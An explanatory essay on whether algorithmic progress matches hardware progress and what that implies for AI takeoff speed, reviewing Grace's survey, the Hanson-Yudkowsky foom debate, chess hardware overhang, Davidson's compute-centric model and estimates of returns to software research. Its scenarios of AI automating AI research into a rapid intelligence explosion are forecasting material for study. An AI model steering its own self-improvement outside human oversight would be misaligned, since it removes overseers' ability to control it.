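# Algorithmic progress rivaling hardware as an argument about AI takeoff

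## What is the claim, and where did Yudkowsky and Hanson stand on it?

Computers get better at a task when engineers build faster or cheaper chips, and also when programmers find methods that reach the same answer in fewer steps. In several fields where people have tried to measure both, better methods have added roughly as much as better chips. Since the early 2010s, some researchers have used that comparison to reason about how fast artificial intelligence could improve once AI systems do the research themselves. New chips need factories that take years to build, while a new algorithm can run on existing machines the same day. So if a large share of progress comes from algorithms, perhaps much of future progress could come very quickly.

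Algorithmic progress means "better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware", as MIRI (2013) puts it in *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI.) Software progress is broader and covers every AI gain that does not come from more computing power, including better training data, the further training a model gets after its first long pass over text, and the tools people build around it. Hardware progress means more computation per dollar from better chips. Compute growth is larger than hardware progress because companies can also spend more.

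Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly useful to far beyond human ability, and the dispute is mostly about how long it lasts. In an intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI is improving AI, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good set out in 1965. A software intelligence explosion is one that software progress alone keeps going, with computing power held fixed.

### How the gains compare

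The modern discussion started with figures from Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a survey for MIRI. Grace looked at logic solvers, chess and Go programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar optimization problems, and machine learning. In these areas, gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, or between a third and a half of the total.

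In a 2013 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, quoted an example from a White House advisory report. Over 15 years, computers became 43 million times faster at a benchmark production-planning problem. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. Because the two factors multiply, comparing them in factors of ten is fairer than saying algorithms mattered 43 times as much. Processors supplied 3 of the 7.6 factors of ten and algorithms about 4.6, or about three fifths of the gain. Faster processors doubled the speed every 18 months, and better algorithms doubled it about once a year.

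That puts gains from algorithms at roughly 150 percent of gains from hardware, well outside Grace's own range. Grace says such outliers are to be expected because people write reports about problems where progress has been striking. Grace therefore advised treating many of the estimates as optimistic, and trusting estimates from competitions more than those from problems that somebody picked after seeing the results.

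"Algorithms rival hardware" is a fair summary of progress on some well-studied problems, but it probably overstates software's contribution to computing as a whole. Logic solvers, which decide whether any assignment of true and false values can satisfy a long logical formula, compete regularly on fixed hardware. Their performance in those contests rose by 5 to 15 percent a year, doubling every 5 to 14 years, which is slower than almost anyone's figure for chips. Surveys that chose their problems in retrospect found much faster gains. Chess and Go fit the "about half each" description, though Grace calls the chess estimates very noisy. The physics simulations fit it too, but they were selected to show off software. For factoring, Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from hardware.

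For the language models behind today's AI, estimates of progress are larger and less certain. In a 2026 newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, the writer's personal best guess is that software progress runs at about 10× a year, meaning that each year developers need about a tenth of the computation to train a model to a given level. The writer's 80 percent interval runs from 2× to 50×. Estimates are uncertain because labs rarely disclose how much computation they use, and models reach the top scores on benchmarks before the benchmarks can show a long trend. The post attributes most of the gain to better data, so "software progress" is a better term here than "algorithmic progress". Researchers often multiply physical computing power by software efficiency to get a single number, called effective compute.

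Whether 10× a year rivals hardware depends on what "hardware" covers. By Hanson's 2013 figure, computers had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, or roughly 1.4× a year. Software in language models has improved far faster than that, even at the bottom of the interval. But the computation that developers put into large training runs has also grown much faster than chips have improved. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, gives a doubling every six months between 2012 and 2020, or 4× a year. If chips kept to their long-run pace, they explain about 1.4× of that, and the remaining factor of nearly 3 comes mostly from spending. Software progress could therefore be somewhat slower or somewhat faster than compute growth.

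### Hardware overhang

Part of the worry about a fast takeoff is hardware overhang, where far more computing power is already installed than a good AI algorithm would need. Whoever finds that algorithm can run it immediately, perhaps on many machines, so AI capability jumps.

Chess offers a rare chance to measure a hardware overhang. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how little computing power a modern program, Stockfish 8, would need to play at that level. Hippke ran 10,000 simulated matches between Stockfish, slowed-down copies of itself and older engines, capping the number of positions it could examine per game, and used old benchmarks to translate each cap into a processor speed. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 on the Elo scale for chess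 players at 68 million instructions per second. An Intel 486 processor from 1994 manages about 70 million, so with the right program an ordinary desktop computer could have matched the champion three years before the supercomputer did. Hippke puts the overhang at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, estimates Stockfish's Elo rating on a typical 1997 desktop at about 3,000.

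Hippke did not run the program on a real 486, and gave it a gigabyte of memory, which almost no machine of that era had. He estimates that these details reduce the result only slightly. The result measures the overhang that existed in 1997, which is visible only because programmers later found better methods. One commenter on the post pointed out that it doesn't show whether chess has any overhang left. Programmers used up the overhang gradually, without a jump. By Grace's figures, chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, fairly smoothly for most of that time.

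A large overhang requires existing algorithms to be far from the best possible. Adding binary numbers, for example, never had an overhang, because the obvious method is already nearly optimal. The installed machines must also suit the new algorithm. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on a neural network, scales down to old processors worse than Stockfish does, and some networks may not run on them at all. If advanced AI needs a new kind of chip, the installed machines will help little until factories have made enough of the new chips. Training a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computation than running it, which makes a large overhang more likely, because anyone with the machines to train a network can also run many copies. For a sudden jump, the improvement must also arrive all at once, which did not happen in chess.

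### Yudkowsky's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, thought a sudden jump was likely. He and Hanson had argued about it at length in blog posts in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) later collected the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself so fast that it far surpasses everything else within weeks or hours. Chapter 62 of the book is Yudkowsky's most careful argument for a sudden jump. MIRI first released the chapter as a technical report in April 2013, before Grace's survey came out.

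*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) focuses on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking ability a mind gains by putting its present ability into more computers, faster computers or better algorithms for itself. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron sets off. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is slightly above 1, the reaction grows at a manageable exponential pace, which Yudkowsky takes to be roughly Hanson's picture of AI inside a world economy. If k is well above 1 and there is very little delay between generations, the pile explodes.

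Delay matters as much as k, which is why algorithms are important to the argument. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. Compounded over the 8,760 hours of a year, the second returns more than 6,000-fold. An AI would rewrite its code or rent existing machines rather than wait for a chip factory.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a high k is human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He reasons that if size alone made the difference, evolution would have produced human intelligence much sooner, so most of the difference must come from better mental algorithms. Brains also grew as those algorithms improved, which suggests that extra brain tissue still brought a net benefit. And the fossil record shows no sign that each further step took ten times as long as the one before. If steady pressure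 from blind natural selection produced steady gains, then a mind that uses each gain to search for the next should improve at an accelerating rate. The argument relies on one lineage and on proxies such as skull size, and Yudkowsky concedes that it is hard to quantify.

Two of the twelve observations Yudkowsky lists as possibly relevant concern chess. The first, which counts against him, is that exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only linear gains in rating. The second is that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware. He gives Deep Blue a rating of about 2,700 at 11.8 billion operations per second, while Deep Rybka 3, a commercial program, reached 3,202 on a desktop chip doing 2.4 billion, about a fifth as many. Elsewhere he adds that in any field where computers are visibly improving, one is usually better off with today's algorithms on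 a ten-year-old computer than with ten-year-old algorithms on today's computer. But he draws no growth law from chess, and he concludes from the whole list that no single law covers all twelve cases.

Yudkowsky believed that software had mattered more than hardware throughout the history of AI, and that returns on algorithms would dominate an intelligence explosion. This is a stronger claim than the argument that takeoff will be fast because software matches hardware, so it would be wrong to credit him with that argument. He also says he does not want his view to depend on Moore's Law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Grace later found rough parity between software and hardware, which is, if anything, a little less than he would have guessed for software. The comparison still gives his view modest support, because it shows, in cases people can check, that large gains have come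 without new chips.

Later evidence has weakened the stronger belief in one respect. During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer of the day, and maybe on one from 1996, which would mean an enormous hardware overhang. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Hanson on this point. Modern AI began advancing rapidly in 2012, when researchers ran a much larger neural network than before on graphics chips, and most later progress depended on rapidly growing computing power. This counts against the idea that computing power hardly matters, but it doesn't settle what returns an AI would get from improving software on the enormous amount of hardware that now exists.

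Grace drew a more direct inference about speed, writing that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in somewhere between half a year and five years, we might expect an intelligence explosion to take about that long. This estimate leaves out hardware and treats the doubling time of algorithms as the length of the explosion, on the assumption that a mind made of software improves as fast as its algorithms do. It is very rough, because one doubling is much less than an explosion and the measured rates come from human researchers in fields of very different sizes. Grace acknowledged that better researchers and far more money might make progress faster after human-level AI, and that raw rates of improvement are therefore not strong evidence about what comes next.

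### Hanson's reply

Hanson, the sceptic, attached the most importance to the match between algorithmic and hardware progress. He had seen an early draft of Grace's survey, and in a 2013 post on Overcoming Bias he asked why two such different processes would improve at about the same remarkable pace, when hardly anything else in the economy does. Hardware is made by huge companies with enormous factories and tight coordination, while algorithms come from many small "artisans" who watch and copy one another. Hanson answers that the two probably share a cause, and he goes through four candidates.

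Hanson finds it most plausible that better hardware drives algorithmic progress. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which need too much computation to explore on current machines. As machines improve, researchers can try more of these ideas, and some turn out to beat the old methods. He finds three other explanations less plausible. Digital technologies may simply improve fast because engineers can reason about them so exactly, but many of them don't improve fast. Better software tools may speed up progress in both hardware and algorithms, though practitioners don't usually give those tools much of the credit. New algorithms may secretly make each new generation of chips possible, but Hanson says that isn't the story he has heard.

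A few days later Hanson added a variant, in which people already know the better algorithms but cannot use them yet, because their heavy overheads make them worthwhile only on bigger machines. On either account, algorithmic progress comes largely from hardware progress. An AI that tried to improve its own algorithms on fixed hardware would soon run short of improvements it could find or use. Hanson concludes that there is "less prospect for self-improving algorithms making huge gains".

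He also makes predictions that would count against his view if they failed. Chips had stopped getting much faster at running steps in sequence, but the number of steps they could run at once was still growing. Parallel algorithms should therefore keep improving at the old rate, while strictly sequential ones should slow down. Later, when limits on power use slow parallel hardware too, algorithms should slow by a comparable amount. Economists and AI researchers have since looked for more direct tests. The argument also implies that governments should subsidize hardware research over algorithm research, since better hardware will lead to better algorithms anyway, if a bit later.

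The argument rests on the coincidence that algorithmic progress has matched hardware progress. Grace's warning about selection makes this less impressive, because if people mostly notice fields where algorithms have kept up with chips, there is less to explain. But anyone who discounts the match for this reason also has to discount it as evidence for a fast takeoff. Hippke's chess result is a problem for the variant about overheads, at least in chess, since Stockfish would have played superbly on the machines of the 1990s. It doesn't count against the main hypothesis, because programmers may well have needed the faster machines of later decades to discover what Stockfish does.

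Hanson's list of common causes leaves out the researchers. In his report, Yudkowsky treats Moore's Law as a product of engineers' thinking, so engineers who thought faster would speed it up. The same could hold for algorithms. If human effort has been driving both, then AI systems that multiply that effort should speed up both, and fixed hardware need not stop them. The two men are close to a testable disagreement here about whether ideas or machines are the scarce input. Yudkowsky grants part of Hanson's point, noting that early algorithms perform so poorly on a sufficiently weak computer that improving them step by step is not worthwhile.

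Hanson has a second objection, which people often confuse with this one. In a 2014 Overcoming Bias post about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he asks how a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could out-innovate everybody else combined. In his view, a capable mind is a collection of thousands of good modules, and a system that is much better across the board needs better versions of very many of them. He argues that whatever feedback helps one team write better software will help its rivals too, and that a team that isolates itself to keep its secrets also gives up revenue. He compares expecting such a project to hearing in the year 1000 that "industry" is coming and picturing a blacksmith forging one and waving it in the town square.

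This objection is about where an explosion would happen. Hanson repeats in passing that hardware drives most software innovation, but his objection does not depend on that claim. Software might improve explosively on fixed hardware across thousands of firms at once, and he would still be right about the single project. He also expects rapid growth, forecasting that an economy run by machine minds would double in size every few weeks or months.

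## How does Davidson's compute-centric model turn software and hardware gains into a takeoff speed?

Grace had guessed at the length of an intelligence explosion from the doubling time of algorithms alone. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson combined software, hardware and spending in one growth model and let partly capable AI speed up all three. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them.

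The model weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if firms could profitably hand it over within a year of making that a priority, and if there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it now. The 20 percent mark corresponds to AI that could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output. The three-year figure describes what AI could do, and actual adoption could lag well behind.

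### From computing power to capability

Davidson tracks the effective compute in the largest training run, which is software efficiency times computation per dollar times dollars spent. Because these three factors are multiplied, their growth rates add.

Davidson then assumes that, with enough computation, the algorithms of 2020 could have trained AGI, his term for AI that can do every cognitive task. His central figure for the computation needed is 10^36 arithmetic operations. The range around it comes from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra based partly on the computing power of brains. The largest training run he cites had used about 3 × 10^24 operations, some 300 billion times fewer. The model represents software progress only as a reduction in the number of operations needed to train AGI.

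The distance to cover during takeoff is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can readily do 20 percent of tasks (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Davidson's best guess is 10^4, which puts the 20 percent mark at 10^32 operations, but he finds anything from 10 to 10^8 plausible.

He admits that the evidence for that guess is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it a factor of about 100,000. Comparing human brains suggests a smaller gap of around 100, because a brain 10 percent larger goes with about 5 extra IQ points, so one ten times larger might add 120. But if AI can learn the easy tasks from problems that take seconds and needs problems that take months to learn the rest, the gap would exceed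 100,000.

### Crossing the gap

Suppose the physical compute in the largest training run triples every year. If software stands still, crossing a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute takes about 8.4 years. If software efficiency also triples every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year and the crossing takes about 4.2 years. Software progress that matches the growth in physical compute therefore halves the time, even if AI does nothing to speed up its own development.

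Davidson's own figures give a slower takeoff without feedback. He expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 5 a year while developers could still increase the share of the world's chips used for a single run, and by about 2.5 a year after that. At those rates, crossing the 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years. He assumed software would improve by 31 percent a year, so better algorithms contribute only about one of the four factors of ten. Using a larger share of the chips contributes another, and more and better chips contribute the rest.

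Davidson's model handles feedback with a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the version that Epoch coded and put online. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes three core production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. At each step, the program calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and uses it to look up which tasks AI can now do. It moves people to the remaining tasks, then calculates how much software and chips improve and how much spending grows before the next step.

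If AI takes over half of all research tasks, people can put twice as much effort into the other half, which doubles output. Output can rise further because AI copies may greatly outnumber the people they replaced, but the tasks still done by people eventually limit output. With Davidson's best guess for that bottleneck, the total gain is between twofold and eightfold.

A better algorithm feeds back into AI progress in two ways. It makes the next training run more effective, so AI can take over more tasks, and it lets the same chips run more copies of the AI on tasks it already does. Both gains apply immediately to existing chips. Davidson assumes that once AI can automate about 6 percent of tasks, investors "wake up" and pour money into research and training. AI also enlarges the economy that funds this spending. In a simplified calculation in his full *Takeoff speeds report*, once AI handles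 about a quarter of the tasks, it adds more to the growth of software research than extra human researchers do.

In the ninefold example, suppose feedback doubles the yearly growth factor each year, from 9 to 18 to 36. The gap closes in a little over three years instead of 4.2. The simulations speed up much more abruptly near the end, as Davidson's median doubling times show:

| Years before full automation | Doubling time of computation per dollar (years) | Doubling time of software (years) |
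|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Hardware and software accelerate almost in step, so the three-year result is not a forecast of an explosion driven by software alone.

Including the bottlenecks that the eight-year sum left out lengthens takeoff to about 12 years, and automation then shortens it to 5. Davidson and Epoch ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters. The median fell to about 4 years because low training requirements rule out a very wide gap, and to about 3 because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. Among runs that reached full automation by 2100, takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth and more than 12.5 in another tenth. After allowing for what the model omits, Davidson kept the median at 3 years but widened the range to between 0.3 and 20.

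The training requirement and the gap are the two most influential parameters and among the least certain. When Davidson lowered the median requirement to about 10^31, the median takeoff shrank to 1.7 years.

### Returns to research

How fast research turns into progress depends on its returns, meaning how many times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates returns by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of cumulative effort. For computer chips in general, returns were about 7 between 1970 and 2008 and 4.3 in the following decade. For graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, computation per dollar grew 28 percent a year while cumulative research spending grew 5.4 percent, which gives returns of 5.2. Davidson used that figure and assumed that returns fall as chips approach physical limits.

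The software data were much worse. OpenAI had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew at a rate of 52 percent a year. Tamay Besiroglu's counts of authors suggested that research effort in computer vision had grown about 20 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives roughly 2.5.

Davidson halved this to 1.25, following Cotra. Cotra expected slower gains on something nobody has done before, such as training AGI, than on a standard image benchmark, where researchers can quickly check whether an idea helps. Researchers may also tend to measure progress where it is fastest. Davidson noted that some new algorithms save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, which counts against halving the figure.

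Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had given feedback on the report, argued for keeping the returns at 2.5 because he thought that value fit the evidence better. He also preferred a much lower training requirement, 3 × 10^29, and a gap of 100. With all three changes, AI automates 32 percent of AI research tasks in 2026 in the model, and growth explodes in mid-2028. Davidson estimated that the higher returns alone would bring AGI forward by about three years and make takeoff faster.

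The computer vision data do give 2.5, as Kokotajlo says. But by Besiroglu's counts, effort in language research grew 36 percent a year, and dividing the same 52 percent gain by 36 gives about 1.4 without a discount. The random draws ran from 0.8 to 5, which better reflects how uncertain the value was at the time. Most of that range lies above 1, the level at which software could in theory keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

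By these figures, software had been improving faster than chips, but its research effort had been growing about four times as fast, so each doubling of effort produced far more progress in chips. Two technologies that have improved at similar speeds can therefore speed up by very different amounts when AI multiplies the number of researchers.

### Objections

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer argues that most of the evidence about the gap gives only a lower bound. Some jobs are far harder for AI, relative to people, than others, and comparing brains or language benchmarks captures only part of that variation. The reviewer thinks Davidson should use roughly the largest bound, which would mean a wider gap and a slower takeoff, but he seems to average the bounds instead. Davidson acknowledges that brain comparisons ignore AI's uneven strengths. He also argues that firms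 find it hard to automate part of a job, so AI that can readily take over 20 percent of tasks may already be close to doing all of them. This is a reason to lower the estimate somewhat, but it does not justify averaging lower bounds.

The same reviewer doubts that software and hardware gains simply multiply. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, beat an older design called the LSTM by a margin that grows with the size of the training run. The reviewer extends that trend from runs of 10^24 operations to 10^36 and calculates that a fixed multiplier would understate the software gain about 150-fold, and several such advances could compound to a factor of millions. Takeoff would then be faster, and it would be harder to credit gains to software or hardware separately, since the advantage of some algorithms would appear only on bigger machines, much as Hanson suspected. Davidson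 had noticed this effect but still multiplied the two gains in his model.

A third problem is that the simulation has no lag between developing AI and deploying it. Growth can only keep accelerating towards infinity if the lag between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero. Davidson replies that lags should be small inside AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers. He still lengthened his estimates by about 30 percent to allow for lags and other unmodeled work.

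The code also makes a less visible assumption, because it calculates the compute AI needs for the easiest 5 or 10 percent of tasks from the gap between 20 and 100 percent. Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, and leaves the 20 percent mark alone. The model then lowers the compute needed for the easiest tasks, and the investment boom arrives about two and a half years sooner. A critic who traced this through the code saw no reason why the world should work that way. Davidson replied that if tasks bunch together above the 20 percent mark, they probably bunch together below it too, which is a reasonable default. But the critic also objected to a general lesson Davidson drew, that for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI comes sooner. In reality, whatever slows takeoff, such as a shortage of good data, might delay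 everything else too, and the default does not rule that out.

Finally, Davidson models progress as smooth scaling of existing methods. The reviewer thought that some trick like chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering, might produce AGI within a few years. Trent Kannegieter, whose review argues for longer timelines, thought AI was still one or two major breakthroughs away from abstract reasoning. Davidson gave about a 6 percent chance to a large jump in AI progress around human level, which was the main reason he considered takeoffs of under a year more likely than his simulations indicated.

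### What later evidence has revised

Davidson's software assumption now looks much too slow. He assumed that algorithms for training AGI would double in efficiency every 2.5 years, or improve about sevenfold over seven years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is a doubling in efficiency about every nine months. At that pace, software alone would cross a 10,000-fold gap in about 10 years, compared with about 30 at the 31 percent a year Davidson expected once investors recognize AI's potential. GPT-2 is a low bar, and progress towards AGI may differ, but Epoch's broader best guess of 10× a year is faster still. The faster pace doesn't show that returns to research are higher, because research effort has also been growing quickly.

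The training requirement is harder to check, since nobody has trained an AI that can do everything. Evidence about the easier tasks suggests Davidson's estimate was too high, at least at the bottom of the range. With his best-guess settings, AI begins automating tasks in the wider economy at around 10^30 operations, and somewhat earlier in AI research. The *Takeoff speeds report* expected a billion-dollar training run in 2030 to reach only about 2 × 10^29. Yet by 2026 coding agents, AI systems that write and run software largely on their own, were already raising the productivity of AI research. Either useful automation needs less effective compute than Davidson thought, or effective compute has grown faster. This is weak evidence about the hardest tasks, so the gap between the easier and hardest tasks could be wider than his best guess even if the range should start lower.

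Researchers can now also try to measure the feedback itself. Cunningham and colleagues do this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9 percent per point, and rising.

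### Linked research sectors

The 2023 model let AI speed up software research, chip research and the production of goods, but not research in the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out a general theory in which research sectors form a network and advances in one help the others. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which creates a second feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

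Software research therefore doesn't have to reach the threshold alone, because better chips and more money can make up the difference. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* makes the argument qualitatively, drawing on mathematics by two of its co-authors. It puts the chance that a feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production, and considers acceleration even more likely when all three work together.

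Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other research produced a singularity, where growth in the equations becomes infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if automation advanced fast enough. This 2026 simulation starts with software research already automated and follows growth from there, whereas the three-year figure from 2023 is the time AI needs to become able to do every cognitive task, so the newer figure does not revise the older one.

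## Could software gains alone drive an intelligence explosion?

Davidson's 2023 simulations let software, chips and spending speed up together. Daniel Eth and Davidson asked how far software could get by itself in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their scenario starts once AI systems can do every task in AI research and development. They call such systems ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"). From then on, they hold the number of chips fixed. Better software gets more research out of those chips, and the research yields better software.

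Holding chips fixed is a deliberately unrealistic assumption, since companies would probably keep buying them. The singularity that Davidson and colleagues simulated also drew on some automation in other fields. But the software loop could run faster than the others because it doesn't require building factories, and governments that track AI by tracking chips might miss it.

ASARA would immediately and greatly increase research labour. The chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The first ASARA might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Gains in efficiency would soon raise that number. They roughly estimate that software efficiency,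 which was doubling about every six months, might double every month or two. People disagree about what would happen after that, as the easy improvements run out.

### A toy model

Suppose that AIs do research by writing papers, that each paper is an equal step of progress, and that each AI writes one a month. The papers make the AIs more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. At the start there is one AI, and it takes two papers to double efficiency. Eth and Davidson then compare two assumptions about how many papers each later doubling takes.

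| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months | Papers needed, growing by half each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

The workforce doubles each time software does. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential. If it takes three times as much work, each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last, and progress slows. If it takes only one and a half times as much work, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and the total time stays below 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means software becomes infinitely good after eight months. Real software would reach physical limits first, but it might improve enormously before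 then.

Both cases can be compared by their returns to software research, r. As with chips, r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If each doubling of software needs m times as many papers as the one before, the total number of papers ever written eventually grows m-fold per doubling too, so r = 1 / log₂(m). If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, r is about 0.63, and if it grows by half, r is about 1.7. The boundary between a fizzle and an explosion is an r of 1.

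An r below 1 can still mean fast progress for a while. If software first doubles in a month and r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings improve software about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly the pace of AI progress today, though it would start from much more capable systems. If r is 3, the doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

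### Growth relative to effort

Economists describe the same contest with an equation for how research produces technology. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

where A is the level of the technology, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working side by side duplicate one another's work. Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, effort is proportional to the level of software, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β. Since r = λ/β, that is the same as saying r is above 1.

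During a long period of steady growth, r equals the ratio that Davidson calculated for chips, growth in the technology divided by growth in effort, so people can estimate it before ASARA exists. Because this ratio also depends on effort, software can improve as fast as hardware and still be far from an explosion. Suppose two technologies both improve by 40 percent a year. If effort in the first grows by 20 percent a year, its r is about 2. If effort in the second grows by 80 percent, its r is about 0.5. Full automation would make progress accelerate in the first and slow down in the second, even though both had been improving at the same rate.

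Software is probably behind hardware by this measure. Eth and Davidson guess that r is 1 to 4 for software, or 0.5 to 2 once they allow for a fixed stock of hardware. Davidson's figures are 7 for chips in general and 5 for graphics chips. The chip figures may be too high, because some of the gains came from factories' practice and larger scale. Much of the money in chip research also buys costlier experiments, whereas ASARA mainly supplies labour. Even so, the case for a software explosion relies more on short delays than on unusually high returns.

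### Estimates of r

The most widely used estimate for AI software comes from computer vision. Erdil and colleagues compared the rate of improvement in training efficiency with the number of people publishing on both computer vision and deep learning. Their median r was 1.4, with a 90 percent interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Davidson's 2023 calculation for the same field gave 2.5 despite using a slower rate of progress, so the newer count of researchers must have grown much faster than the older one. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a young field, a narrow count of researchers starts from a low base and grows quickly, which pushes r down.

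They had much better data on Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record the gain from each update and the number of tests they run. The estimate of r for Stockfish was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same research, gives this figure more weight than the others. The median estimates for linear programming, reinforcement learning and logic solvers were 1.1, 1.6 and 3.5, but each of these, like the vision estimate, relies on a single average rate of progress. None of the five results is statistically significantly different from 1. Logic solvers have the highest r even though, by Grace's figures, they improved more slowly than chips. This is possible if research effort in the field grew even more slowly.

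All of these estimates assume that researchers caused the progress. When Erdil and colleagues tested the equation on productivity in the whole US economy, they estimated r at about 0.25 but could not show statistically that research effort had any effect. In software, some of the gains that their method credits to people could come from growing computing power for experiments. The vision data also track the computing power needed to train a system, while the toy model depends on the computing power needed to run one. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI found nearly the same pace of improvement for both in image recognition, with efficiency doubling every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running.

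### From 1.4 to 1.2

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) take the estimate of 1.4 from computer vision and adjust it for what they think it leaves out. They count software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of copies of the AI would.

| What the step allows for | r after the step | Basis |
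|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 | Data from one field |
| More capable models | 2.8 | Some data, then judgement |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 | Judgement |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 | Judgement |
| No move to larger hardware | 1.7 | Comparison of two datasets |
| Worsening returns by 2030 | 1.2 | Rate of progress from data, limits from judgement |

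The estimate of r doubles from 1.4 to 2.8 because, when training becomes twice as efficient, developers can train a more capable model with the same compute instead of the same model with half the compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the more capable model is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on 2. They then raise r to 4 to account for fine-tuning, prompting and tools built around the model, with a discount because these methods may soon run out of easy gains on any one model.

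The steps from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 1.7 are meant to address a worry, going back to Hanson, that past software gains depended on growing hardware. More computing power has let researchers run more experiments of any given size each year, and that help would end if hardware stopped growing. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter for this, because they think the most important experiments are about as large as the leading training runs, and the number of those that labs can run has not grown. No measurement supports the size of the cut.

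Growing hardware has also let researchers make easy improvements that work only on bigger machines. To account for the loss of these, Davidson and Houlden compare two doubling times. OpenAI's estimate for image recognition, which holds performance fixed, is 16 months, and the Epoch estimate behind the 1.4 is 9 months, so they multiply 3 by 9/16. This is the better supported of the two hardware adjustments, but OpenAI's data end in 2019 and Epoch's in 2022, so part of the gap may reflect the different years.

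The last step is to assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from the best it could ever be, and that r falls linearly to zero as software approaches that limit. Each tenfold improvement then lowers r by 0.17, for a total drop of about 0.5 by 2030.

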